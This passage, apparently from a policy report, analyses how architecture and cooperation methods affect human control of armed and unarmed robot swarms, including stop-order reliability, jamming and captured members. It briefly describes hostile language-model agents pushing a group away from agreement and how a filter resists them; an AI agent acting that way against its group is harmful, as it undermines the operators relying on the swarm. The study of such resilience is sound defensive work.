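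The officer can anticipate which squad will be where, but not necessarily what each leader will decide within its area. A cap on strikes works if the officer divides it up beforehand. With ten leaders and a cap of ten, each squad may strike once, and a squad that finds no launcher leaves its strike unused unless the leaders can trade strikes. The hierarchy also lets the officer halt one squad, such as the one nearest a hospital, while the others carry on.

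### Ensemble-level control

The officer broadcasts one order to the whole group, and each robot decides how to carry it out. The robots agree on which of them searches each hangar through a method such as voting or an auction, and no robot assigns tasks to the rest.

No robot has a special role, so losing one does not break the officer's link to the others. However, a robot that misses a broadcast keeps following its previous order, and this may go unnoticed.

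The main weakness of this architecture is that the robots' specific actions may not be predictable in advance, particularly if they coordinate only by reacting to one another, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn. Limits that each robot can enforce alone, such as a boundary or a shutdown time, suit this architecture well because one broadcast can set them for the whole swarm. Intervening is straightforward if the officer wants the whole swarm to do the same thing. It is harder to turn back only the drones near the control tower if the officer does not know which ones they are. One solution is to broadcast a conditional order, so that only drones within 200 metres of the tower turn back.

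### Behavioural control

Every robot carries a library of stored behaviours, such as searching, tracking and returning to base, and the officer selects one. The robots handle the details, for example by sharing which hangars they have covered. They may also change behaviour in response to what they detect, even without radio contact. A robot that finds a launcher might switch from searching to tracking or even attacking. As with ensemble-level control, the loss of any single robot does not disable the swarm.

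Engineers can test each behaviour beforehand, which helps the officer anticipate what the swarm will do. They also have to test the switches between behaviours, and a library of six allows up to 6 × 5 = 30. Designers can limit the swarm most strongly by leaving a behaviour out. If the library contains no attack, the robots have no program for attacking, whatever their sensors detect. The library also limits how the officer can intervene. The officer can call the robots back if it includes a return to base and they receive the order, but cannot make them do something that nobody programmed.

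Behavioural control overlaps with the other architectures because it describes the content of an order more than its route. An officer could broadcast the chosen behaviour to every robot or send it through squad leaders. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief by the same two researchers, lists selecting a stored behaviour as both a type of command and a control architecture.

### Why architecture and cooperation method are separate

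Scharre's earlier list, from 2015, runs from centralised and hierarchical control to "coordination by consensus" and "emergent coordination". The list is useful as a scale of decentralisation, but it mixes architecture with cooperation method. Centralised and hierarchical control describe who assigns the tasks, while consensus and emergence describe how the robots coordinate with each other. A swarm can use both leaders and voting, which the list might obscure. For example, ten squad leaders could vote on which of them takes the runway and then command their own squads.

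Later lists have a similar problem. *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) includes "bio-inspired" control alongside centralised, distributed and hierarchical control, although a rule copied from a flock of birds can also be distributed.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate control architectures from cooperation methods, and think any of their four cooperation methods could in theory go with any of the four architectures. Leader-following is most common in centralised and hierarchical swarms. For human control, the separation lets a reviewer check separately whether a stop order will arrive and what the robots will do until it does. A swarm may pass one check and fail the other, for example if its members cooperate predictably but cannot be recalled.

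### A stop order to 100 robots

Suppose the officer learns that civilians are on the airfield and orders all 100 robots to stop. Each message from the officer has a 10% chance of getting lost. For simplicity, assume that a controller or leader that receives the order always passes it on.

Under centralised control, every order passes through one robot. There is a 90% chance that it receives the order and all 100 robots stop, and a 10% chance that none do. Under hierarchical control, ten leaders have nine followers each. Losing a leader cuts off its nine followers, and if a working leader misses the order, its whole squad of ten carries on. If messages are lost independently, the chance that all ten leaders receive the order is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a broadcast, every robot has to receive the order itself, and the chance that all 100 do so is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

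| How the order travels | Robots expected to miss it | Chance that all 100 receive it | Chance that at least 50 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one controller | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Through ten leaders | 10 | 35% | 0.16% |
| By broadcast to all | 10 | 0.003% | Practically zero |

The expected number of drones that miss the order is ten in every case, but the risks differ. If each drone carries a large bomb, even one that misses the order could cause a disaster, so the broadcast is the most worrying choice. If each carries a small charge, the 10% chance that the entire swarm continues may be worse.

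The robots can make the broadcast more reliable by repeating it to each other. Suppose three neighbours that have the order each repeat it to a given robot, and each repeat also has a 10% chance of being lost. The robot misses the order only if the original broadcast and all three repeats fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Across the swarm, the expected number of robots that miss the order falls from 10 to 0.01.

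The neighbours may have missed the broadcast too. If only neighbours that heard the officer directly can relay the order, each neighbour gets it to the robot with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot's chance of missing the order is then 0.1 × 0.19³, or about 0.0007, and further rounds of repetition reduce it.

Relaying the order through neighbouring robots is probably more reliable than having the officer broadcast it four times. Four broadcasts would also cut a robot's chance of missing the order to 0.0001 if each failed independently, but a hangar that blocks one broadcast would probably block them all. The robot's neighbours transmit from other positions and may have a clear path to it.

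Machine-machine interaction can therefore be a means of human control. No person approves the individual repetitions of the order, but they bring the officer's decision to robots that would otherwise have continued the attack. The argument that interaction removes human control does not account for this possibility.

Simulations suggest that repeating messages makes swarms quite tolerant of message loss. *Buzz* (2015), which presents a programming language for swarms, describes a test in which robots had to agree on the highest identification number in the group. Lost messages had a noticeable effect only at very high loss rates, such as 95%. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), simulated drones formed a picture without a central controller and tolerated message losses of up to 60%, except at short radio ranges. These experiments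 tested agreement and formation flying, so they are only indirect evidence about stop orders.

### How long it takes, and how the officer knows

An order can spread quickly if robots repeat it to one another. *Diffusion of Information in Robot Swarms* (2011) models a message as an infection. If every robot that has the message passes it to three new robots in each step, the number of informed robots quadruples each time, so a message that starts with one robot reaches a hundred in four steps and a thousand in five. This is close to a best case, because robots often repeat the message to neighbours that already have it. If 100 robots fly in a line and each can reach only the next, a message from one end takes 99 steps to reach the other.

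The officer also needs to know whether the order has arrived. *A Parallel Distributed Strategy for Arraying a Scattered Robot Swarm* (2015) uses an "echo" algorithm for this:

1. The first robot sends the message to all its neighbours.
2. A robot that receives it for the first time remembers the sender and passes the message to its other neighbours.
3. Once it has heard from all of those, it sends the message back to the robot it remembered.
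4. When the first robot has heard back from all its neighbours, every robot in the network has the message.

If the echo finishes, the officer can be certain that the robots received the order, but not that they obeyed it. A robot that crashes halfway through can leave its neighbours waiting for a reply. The officer then gets no confirmation and cannot tell whether one robot or fifty missed the order.

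### Why jamming changes the calculation

The probability of 0.0001 is correct only if the four losses are independent, but a jammer can block all four messages at once. If there is a 5% chance that a jammer is blocking every radio link over the airfield when the officer gives the order, each robot's chance of missing the order is at least 0.05, or 500 times the calculated figure, however many neighbours repeat it. A software fault common to all the robots would have a similar effect.

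A weak jammer that blocks the officer's signal may not block signals between neighbouring robots, so the order can still spread if at least one robot receives it. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmission from 50 metres away arrives 10,000 times stronger than an equally powerful one from 5 kilometres away.

Because a stronger jammer could block the officer's signal, the designers have to decide beforehand what the robots do when they receive none. They could give the robots permission to attack for two minutes at a time, so that the attack ends unless the officer renews the permission. Jamming would then end the attack rather than prevent the officer from stopping it, but the enemy could also use a jammer to protect a legitimate target.

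### UNIDIR's comparison on five attributes

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank the architectures on five attributes, assuming that everything else, such as the swarm's size and surroundings, stays the same. The rankings are relative expert judgements, not measurements. The researchers devised the attributes for their study and note that no group of swarm developers has endorsed them. The table contains only comparisons that their text supports.

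| Attribute | What it means | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The swarm continues its task despite lost robots or links | Ensemble-level and behavioural control do better than centralised and hierarchical control |
| Predictability | The operator can tell beforehand how the swarm will carry out a task | Centralised and behavioural control do better than ensemble-level control |
| Influence | The operator can intervene and change what the swarm does | Ensemble-level and behavioural control tend to allow less |
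| Speed | The swarm acts soon after the operator gives a command | Ensemble-level and behavioural control tend to be faster |
| Sophistication | The technology is advanced, and potentially able to do complex tasks | Ensemble-level and behavioural control rank higher than centralised control |

No architecture is best on all five attributes, because some advantages have the same cause as the drawbacks. Putting one robot in control makes the plan easier to predict, but the enemy can then disable the swarm by destroying that robot. Spreading decisions over many robots removes this weakness, but then no robot has the whole plan for the officer to inspect. Behavioural control is a partial exception, since its stored responses make a sophisticated swarm fairly predictable, but it loses much of this advantage in situations nobody foresaw.

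The most important attribute depends on the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may matter most in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed in an attack on soft targets, which have little protection.

The study's ranking on influence is open to doubt. It is based on the argument that more advanced swarms depend less on human input during a mission, but a robot that needs fewer orders may still obey just as many. If an ensemble-level swarm stops as soon as it receives a broadcast, the officer has considerable influence over it, even though it could have continued alone. The officer may still find such a swarm hard to steer.

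### Speed depends on size

Specialists also disagree about which architectures are faster. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) say centralised control has low communication delay and expect more elaborate architectures to have longer delays, which is roughly the reverse of UNIDIR's ranking.

Both views may be right for swarms of different sizes. A controller that sends one message every 10 milliseconds can give separate orders to 9 robots in 0.09 seconds, to 99 in about a second and to 999 in about ten. This fits with *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025), which reports severe delays when control centres have to manage hundreds or thousands of drones. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes a delay that grows in proportion to the number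 of drones under central control but stays constant when the drones communicate locally. The constant delay applies to exchanges between neighbours, but an order that has to cross the whole swarm generally takes longer in a bigger one.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report one expert's view that hierarchical control works particularly well in small groups, because orders take longer to pass down as the group grows. With the same 10-millisecond messages, ten leaders receive their orders in 0.1 seconds, and each leader can pass them to nine followers in another 0.09 seconds if the squads' radios do not interfere with each other. The total of 0.19 seconds is much slower than a single broadcast but about five times as fast as one controller addressing 99 robots, so hierarchy can still be a good choice for a large swarm when the alternative is central control.

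### A test with failing robots

In *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024) measured some of these trade-offs in 2,000 simulated trials. Small ground robots had to visit every part of a four-by-four-metre arena. In two decentralised designs, the robots moved at random, and in one of these, hovering drones signalled them to leave crowded areas. In the other three designs, drones directed the robots through a self-organised hierarchy, from a single position of command, or along routes planned in advance.

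With eight working ground robots, the three more centralised designs covered at least 99.9% of the arena on average. The decentralised designs covered about 92% and took roughly twice as long. When half the robots failed partway through, the decentralised designs finished with about 80% coverage, compared with 60% for the more centralised ones. But the decentralised designs ran for much longer, and they had no meaningful lead after the same amount of time.

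This weakens the general claim that decentralised swarms cope better with losses, but it does not refute UNIDIR's ranking on resilience. Only ground robots failed in these trials, never the drones that directed them, so the trials provide good evidence about losing followers but none about losing a controller. The researchers acknowledge that a drone failure would affect every design except the purely random one. The trials also measured how quickly the robots finished a task, whereas UNIDIR's speed attribute concerns how quickly a swarm responds to a command.

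### Mixed designs

Engineers often combine architectures to get some of the advantages of each. The CCAST team in DARPA's OFFSET programme did this with its swarm, for which it had 183 ground and air vehicles (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). One commander chooses tactics from a library, as in behavioural control. In the tactic for surveying a building, for example, four drones inspect the sides and a fifth inspects the roof. Unless the commander names the vehicles, a central program called the dispatcher assigns the nearest suitable ones, as in centralised control. Each vehicle then plans its own route.

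The commander can therefore give one instruction instead of five flight plans and still override the dispatcher's choice of vehicles. The radio network is the weak point because vehicles need a direct line of sight to a base station, which a building or tree can block. Messages between vehicles also go through the network, so a drone with a clear view of the station cannot pass a stop order directly to one whose view is blocked.

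In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) tested a different mixture, based on neighbour-to-neighbour links, with real robots and in simulation. The robots arrange themselves into a hierarchy under one "brain" robot. Instructions travel down from neighbour to neighbour, and sensor data travel up. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues with the same goals.

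In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had a two-thirds chance of failing, and those that could still move reorganised themselves in every trial. After a 30-second loss of all communication, the swarm recovered each time and left behind at most three robots. The design was fully reliable with up to 125 robots, but with 220 or more, about a fifth of the trials did not form the intended hierarchy in time.

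This ability to recover can also make the swarm harder for a person to control. If the brain crashed before passing on an officer's stop order, its successor would continue with the old goals and might never receive the order. In one experiment, leadership also moved to the robot that first proposed the winning route through a wall, so an officer could not rely on the same robot remaining in charge. The robots operated without a remote control station, so these tests of how well the swarm stays together did not measure how well a person can stop it.

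*LAEI* (2026) proposes a looser combination, in which each drone still makes its own decisions while another layer keeps the group consistent with its mission. Scharre had suggested that the best swarm would change its method of control during an operation, using bandwidth when it is available and deciding locally when it is not.

Sadik and colleagues simulated such switching for disaster response. A large language model monitors the swarm and chooses between centralised control, hierarchical control and "holonic" control, in which drones form their own teams and communicate with their neighbours. Their adaptive swarm grew to 126 drones, while a purely centralised one never exceeded 20. This result follows largely from their assumption that centralised control needs much more power per drone as the swarm grows. In a swarm of N drones, each uses 10 + 5N watts under centralised control, 10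 + 3√N in a hierarchy and 11 in a holonic swarm. With 100 drones, each would therefore use 510, 40 or 11 watts, respectively.

The language model sends the operator a notice when it changes the architecture, but the change also affects which robots must receive the next order. An officer who sends a stop order to the former controller might not stop any robots. It would be safer to have a separate stop order that every robot accepts and repeats under any architecture. Each robot would have to check the order's digital signature before accepting or repeating it, because a forged order would spread as quickly as a real one.

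## Cooperation methods: how members settle who does what

After a swarm receives an order, its members have to work out who does what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four cooperation methods: following a leader, reaching consensus by voting or auction, maximising a utility function, and emergent coordination, in which robots simply react to one another. Designers can combine them, so a swarm might pool its sensor data by consensus and still follow a leader's route. The methods differ in what people fix before launch, what they can change during the mission, and what they leave to the machines.

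### Following a leader

In the simplest version, a lead robot sets the course and the others keep their positions relative to it. The leader can also plan a path for each robot after the operator picks the locations of interest.

A leader can have a great deal of power even if the followers' software doesn't define one. Suppose the four drones in a line that averaged their wind measurements use the same rule to agree on how far east of a road to fly. They start with 0, 4, 8 and 20 metres and would normally settle on 8, but the operator tells drone D to stay at 20 and ignore its neighbour.

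| Round | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Drone D (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 60 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20 |

All four end up at 20, although the operator commanded only D. A stops adjusting only when it matches B, B only when it is midway between A and C, and C only when it is midway between B and D. All three conditions hold only when A, B and C match D.

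Steering through D is slow because D is at the end of the line. The remaining gap halves only about every 14 rounds, whereas the slowest gap would halve about every seven rounds if C were the leader. An operator who needs a fast response should therefore choose a well-connected leader.

Before launch, people set which robots may lead and how strongly the others respond to their neighbours. During the mission, people can give the leader a new value or appoint another leader. The machines decide how each follower reaches the leader's value, including the positions it passes through. A leader that acts as a planner also assigns tasks to the robots.

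### A faulty or captured member

The followers cannot detect why D's figure stays fixed. They moved to 20 because of the operator's order, but they would have done the same if D's sensor had been stuck at 20 or if an enemy had captured D and held its figure there.

An enemy can also prevent a legitimate leader from bringing the swarm to agreement. If the operator holds D at 20 and an enemy holds A at 0, B and C settle at about 6.7 and 13.3, so the members never agree. If the enemy changes A's figure to −20, B and C move to about −6.7 and 6.7. The enemy can keep shifting both in this way without tampering with either directly.

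The usual defence is to ignore extreme values. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes the procedure, which is designed to withstand F bad members. Each robot sorts the values it receives, discards up to F of those above its own and up to F of those below, and averages the rest with its own value.

For example, suppose five drones can all communicate with one another. Four uncompromised drones have the figures 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a captured one sends 100. Without a filter, the average is 26. With F = 1, the drone whose figure is 8 discards the 100 and the 6, and averages 7, 8 and 9 to get 8. The captured drone can still shift the others' figures slightly by sending a plausible value such as 9, but it cannot move them outside the range from 6 to 9.

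This protection requires many links. In the line of four drones, no drone has more than one neighbour on either side, so with F = 1 each drone discards everything it receives and never moves. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* that large teams may not have links this dense, and that checking whether a network qualifies is a very hard computing problem.

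The filter also weakens human control, because it cannot distinguish an operator's leader from an impostor. If the drone sending 100 is the legitimate leader, the others ignore it. The operator needs at least F + 1 leaders sending the same value for one to get through, and this works only if the enemy has captured no more than F drones. A digital signature, like the one on a stop order, would be a cleaner solution, because followers could exempt a signed value from the filter.

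Researchers have several ways to cope with sparse networks. In *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025), robots relay messages over several hops, which lets followers track a leader's changing value with fewer direct links. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a controller that restricts the robots' movements to keep their network robust enough. For networks that cannot protect every robot, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) guarantees agreement for only a subset of the normal followers. An operator relying on that guarantee would need to know which drones it leaves out.

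In Ballotta and colleagues' method, a receiver assesses the sender by the physical radio signal, such as the direction it comes from, rather than by the message's content. The receiver gives each transmission a trust score between 0 and 1, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total for that sender. It uses a neighbour's messages only while that total is at least zero. Scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 give totals of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the receiver starts to use the neighbour's messages after the second one.

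Early scores are unreliable, so each robot also gives some weight to its own starting value, and that weight shrinks over time. If a robot that started at 8 gives that value half the weight, and its neighbours' messages produce a corrupted average of 26, it moves only to 17. The more slowly the weight shrinks, the closer the robots end up to the right answer, but the longer they take to agree.

The method works without dense links, but the trust scores must be right on average. Ballotta and colleagues tested it in simulations of vehicle convoys with spoofed members. It would probably be less effective against a genuine drone that an enemy has reprogrammed, because that drone transmits with its own radio from its actual position.

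### Votes and auctions

In a vote, each robot backs the option that looks best from where it is. People set the options, the order in which the software compares them, and the majority required. The order can decide the result. Suppose one robot ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, and by the same margin B beats C and C beats A. If the software compares A with B and then the winner with C, the robots take route C. If it starts with B and C, they take route A, so a programmer who picked the order for convenience has determined the route without knowing it. During the mission, an operator can remove a route from the ballot, but only the machines decide how to vote on the remaining routes.

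Auctions are better for dividing work. For example, if three robots have to inspect three sites, one each, every robot bids the number of minutes its trip to each site would take.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot R1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Robot R2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Robot R3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

A simple rule is to accept the lowest remaining bid each time. R1 gets site 1 with a bid of 2 minutes and R3 gets site 3 with a bid of 4, which leaves R2 with site 2 at 8, a total of 14 minutes. The best assignment sends R1 to site 2, R2 to site 1 and R3 to site 3, which takes 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 minutes. The simple rule gives a worse total because sending R1 to site 1 instead of R2 saves one minute there but adds four at site 2.

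The robots can do this without an auctioneer. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a method in which each robot keeps a list of the best bid it knows for every task and compares lists with its neighbours. R1 and R2 both claim site 1 at first, but when R2 learns of R1's lower bid, it withdraws and claims site 2.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such an auction ends without conflicting claims and achieves at least half the best possible score. If a trip scores 10 minus its minutes, the simple rule scores 16 points and the best assignment 19, so the rule is well above the guaranteed minimum of 9.5. The main condition is diminishing returns, meaning that assigning some tasks must not make another task more valuable. Lifting a beam that needs two robots breaks this condition, because the first robot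 adds nothing without the second.

Tasks can also overlap, so that completing one makes another less valuable. If photographs of two sites would show the same crack in a dam, for example, the second trip is worth less once the first has taken place. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) therefore awards one task at a time, so the remaining robots can revise their bids.

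### Removing a site by human order

Now the operator removes site 2 because a rescue helicopter is landing there. Under the simple rule, R1 and R3 keep their sites, R2 stays behind, and the total falls from 14 to 6. If the robots had been using the best assignment instead, R1 would switch from site 2 to site 1, and R2, which was due to visit site 1, would stay behind. The total would again be 6.

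The operator has decided which sites are eligible, but not which robot goes to each. In the second case, the order also changed which robot visits a site the operator never mentioned. If site 1 is a hospital and R1 is the noisiest robot, the operator may want to know about this change before the robots leave. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review, describes a scheme in which a human supervisor has to approve the auction's result. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also lets the operator assign specific robots to a mission, for cases where the automatic assignment does not match what the operator intended.

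A human cancellation has to override the robots' bids. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests one auction method in which a robot can release a task but cannot erase another robot's stronger claim. This makes sense among robots, since a drone that withdraws should not cancel its neighbour's work. If a human cancellation worked the same way, site 2 could stay on the list. The cancellation needs a separate message type that removes the site regardless of bids and prevents an outdated list from restoring it.

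Lost messages can also disrupt the auction itself. If R2 never receives R1's bid, both go to site 1 and neither goes to site 2. In an inspection, this wastes a trip, but with armed drones, two may strike where the officer planned for one. A captured robot can cause similar trouble by bidding zero for a site and never going there. Designers can program the swarm to reopen the auction if no robot reports from the site by a deadline.

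Lott and Honary compared six ways of dividing tasks, using four simulated robots and mostly ten targets. When the robots had to agree on a complete assignment before moving, two methods stayed stable under every kind of message loss tested. Three others, including a version of the auction by Choi and colleagues, sometimes failed to produce a stable or usable assignment as communication got worse. In one of the two reliable methods, each robot solves the whole assignment problem itself instead of bidding. To do this, each robot would need all nine costs in the example, or 10,000 with 100 robots and 100 sites.

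Robots can also hold an auction without sending messages. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates where the others are, calculates everyone's bids and applies the lowest-bid rule itself. Jamming the radio does not stop such an auction, but errors in these estimates can disrupt it. If R2 wrongly estimates that R1 is four minutes from site 1, it calculates that its own bid of three has won. An operator monitoring the radio would also see no bids from which to predict the outcome.

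Cummings, How and colleagues tested this division of labour in a simulated four-vehicle mission in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. A person approved which tasks went into the plan, and the vehicles bid for them. Weapon release always needed human approval. People who worked with the planner but changed about 30% of its plans found up to 50% more targets than an operator who accepted every plan, but they did not track targets or carry out strikes any better.

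These results come from only nine of the 31 participants, because the others did not follow the instruction to review plans at set intervals. They are decent evidence that a person can help by choosing the tasks, but weaker evidence that most operators will.

### Goals, penalties and prohibitions

A utility function gives every possible plan a score, and the swarm chooses the plan with the highest one. People set which aims count towards the score and how much weight each gets, and they may be able to change the weights during the mission. The machines decide how to trade one aim against another in each situation.

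Suppose six unarmed drones photograph damaged electricity pylons after a storm. They earn 10 points for each pylon and lose 1 for each minute of the mission and 5 for each flight across a corridor that rescue helicopters use. One plan covers six pylons in 20 minutes without entering the corridor and scores 60 − 20 = 40. Another covers eight pylons in 25 minutes with one crossing and scores 80 − 25 − 5 = 50. The swarm chooses the second plan and flies through the corridor, which nobody wanted. The designers meant the 5-point penalty as a warning, but it equals only half the points for one pylon.

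Raising the penalty to 20 cuts the second plan's score to 35, so the swarm stays out of the corridor. The next day, crossing it would let the drones photograph eleven pylons in 30 minutes. That plan scores 110 − 30 − 20 = 60, so they enter the corridor again.

Before the swarm compares scores, a hard prohibition removes every plan with a crossing, so no number of pylons can outweigh the prohibition. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must eventually visit region A and then always avoid region B.

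Prohibitions have drawbacks too. If a drone on the far side of the corridor runs low on battery, it may have no permitted way home. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether it should land where it is or cross in an emergency. Each prohibition they add also makes it more likely that two of them will conflict.

A prohibition does not remove uncertainty either. If the penalty for entering the corridor is 1,000 points and there is a 2% chance that a GPS error will put a drone there, the expected penalty is only 20 points, and the swarm will take that risk for three more pylons. If entry is prohibited instead, somebody has to decide how much risk counts as a violation, for instance by setting a 30-metre safety margin. Likewise, a rule against attacking civilians may be absolute, but a drone can apply it only by estimating who is a civilian, and people have to choose how certain that estimate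 must be.

Some limits apply to the group as a whole, such as allowing no more than two drones over a village at once. Jamming can disrupt a shared count, so designers can instead create two digital permits and let a drone enter only while it holds one. If each drone deletes its own copy of a permit before sending it to another drone, a lost message reduces the number of drones that may enter.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let operators change a team's goal during a mission. One version had five checkboxes for aims such as covering ground, tracking targets and saving fuel. A ticked aim had a weight of 1 and an unticked one usually 0.05, so the vehicles might still pursue an unticked aim when no higher-weighted task was available. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight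 of 0 when unticked so that the planner would not schedule an attack without the operator's permission.

A weight of zero removes the reward for an attack but does not forbid one. If the system has other goals, an attack might still serve one of them, for example by clearing a shorter route. The firmer safeguard in this experiment was the requirement that a person approve every weapon launch.

Changing the weights can also have side effects. When operators gave priority to covering ground, the vehicles did not carry out the search tasks operators had created and stopped tracking the targets they had found. Among the 30 participants, being able to change the goal did not significantly affect overall mission performance. But those with checkboxes answered questions about the situation more accurately than those with a fixed goal, perhaps because choosing the aims helped them follow what the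 vehicles were doing.

### No joint plan to inspect

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts compare emergent coordination to a jazz ensemble, in which each musician responds to what the others play.

If 25 drones each move away from any neighbour closer than 100 metres and settle into a roughly square grid, they span about 400 by 400 metres. If the operator broadcasts a new distance of 200 metres, the swarm spreads over about four times the area. The operator can predict roughly how far the swarm will spread, but not which drone will end up above a school.

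After an auction, the operator can look up which robot is going to site 2 in the robots' lists. The spreading drones have no such lists. Each one stores only its own next movement, so even complete access to their memories would not reveal a joint plan. The operator could instead forecast their movements by running a fast simulation from their current positions, but the forecast becomes less reliable as wind and sensor errors accumulate, and nothing makes the drones follow it.

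Before launch, people choose the local rules and test the patterns those rules produce. During the mission, people can change a rule for all the drones or change the surroundings, for example by placing a radio beacon that the drones avoid. The drones alone settle which drone goes where, and only as they move.

An enemy can also change the surroundings. A hostile drone that flies into the group makes its neighbours move aside, just as a member would, without breaking any encryption. A captured member can do the same. A filter for false messages would not help, because the drones are reacting to a real position.

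### Robots that negotiate in words

Language models are a new way to carry out these methods. In *D-VLC* (2026), a team of household robots uses a leader-follower arrangement. The leader's model breaks a vague request into tasks that suit each robot, the followers' models comment on the proposal, and the software saves the dialogue as text. An operator could read this text more easily than a table of bids. However, a robot's stated reason for taking a task may not be what produced the choice, and nobody can read a long discussion in the seconds before a strike.

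Reaching agreement this way is unreliable so far, at least with small models. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 model-driven agents agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was hostile or had a reason to prefer one number. Of 600 runs, 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present cut the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

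Most of the failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number. A swarm that stalls like this needs a fallback, such as hovering or returning home, and people have to choose it before launch.

Anand and Pappas (2026) added hostile agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. In theory, a fully linked group of N members can reach exact agreement despite B hostile ones if N is at least 3B + 1, so seven members can withstand two. In one set of ten trials, fifteen honest agents facing two hostile ones agreed only once. When the software removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, the group agreed in all ten. The hostile agents pushed towards the extremes, where the filter removes proposals, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that subtler agents could evade it.

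The models in both experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. Larger ones might do better, but a small drone may not be able to carry them. It seems wiser to have a model interpret the operator's request and an ordinary algorithm divide the work. *CommandSwarm* (2026) partly follows this approach. A language model turns a spoken or written command into a behaviour tree, a structured program of actions and conditions, and other software checks the tree against a list of permitted actions before the robots run it. As with a library of stored behaviours, designers can leave attacks off the list so that a misunderstood command cannot produce one.

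### One broadcast, four results

The table compares the methods on the first three tests of control, assuming that the same orders reach the robots in each case. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Method | Anticipate | Limit | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | Good if people know who leads and the leader is sound | Good for the route, but each follower needs its own boundary | One new value redirects the group, with a delay |
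| Consensus | Good once the robots have agreed, if the operator can see the result | Strong for tasks, since people control the list | Removing a task works if the order outranks every bid |
| Utility function | Moderate, because the weights can combine in unexpected ways | Strong with a prohibition, weak with a penalty | New weights work quickly but may disturb other tasks |
| Emergent coordination | Weak for individual drones, better for the overall pattern | Good for boundaries, weak for particular tasks | Easy to change a rule for all, hard to redirect a few |

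The differences remain even if the control architecture is the same. Under ensemble-level control, an officer broadcasts a single order to leave site 2 alone, and every drone receives it.

In an auction, the drones delete site 2 from their lists and none bids for it, though one may still fly over it on the way to site 3. If the drones use a utility function and the order only sets the reward for site 2 to zero, the function no longer rewards inspecting the site but does not penalise flying over it. Drones that coordinate by spreading out have no list of sites, so the order has no effect unless the designers have translated it into a rule about where the drones may fly. In a leader-follower swarm, the leader obeys and turns away, but a follower 100 metres to its left may pass directly over the site.

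The officer would do better to broadcast an exclusion zone around site 2 that overrides the cooperation method in every drone. All four swarms would then stay away, provided their navigation works.

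## What an operator can command, understand and stop

The operator of a hundred drones watches a summary on a screen and gives orders to the group, whereas a pilot flying one drone watches its camera and moves it with a stick. An exclusion zone protects a site only if the operator knows the site needs protecting and sends the order in time.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), gives three reasons for keeping a human operator. People can notice when the software is failing, they may have information that the robots' sensors cannot supply, and they can change the goal. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca adds that a person can take responsibility for high-risk decisions, but considers meaningful human control of swarms a significant unsolved challenge.

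### Five kinds of command

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe five ways to command a swarm. The examples for choosing a behaviour and setting bounds are illustrations.

| Command | Example | What the machines still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level task | Go to area B, look for red things and form a boundary around them | Routes, spacing and who does what |
| Higher-level intent | Isolate the danger, secure the perimeter and clear a path for fire engines | What a secure perimeter is, and how to create one |
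| Choice of a stored behaviour | Switch from searching to returning home | How to carry out the behaviour |
| Approval of a proposed plan | Accept, reject or ask for more data | What to propose |
| Bounds of place and time | Stay in this area and finish by noon | Everything the bounds leave open |

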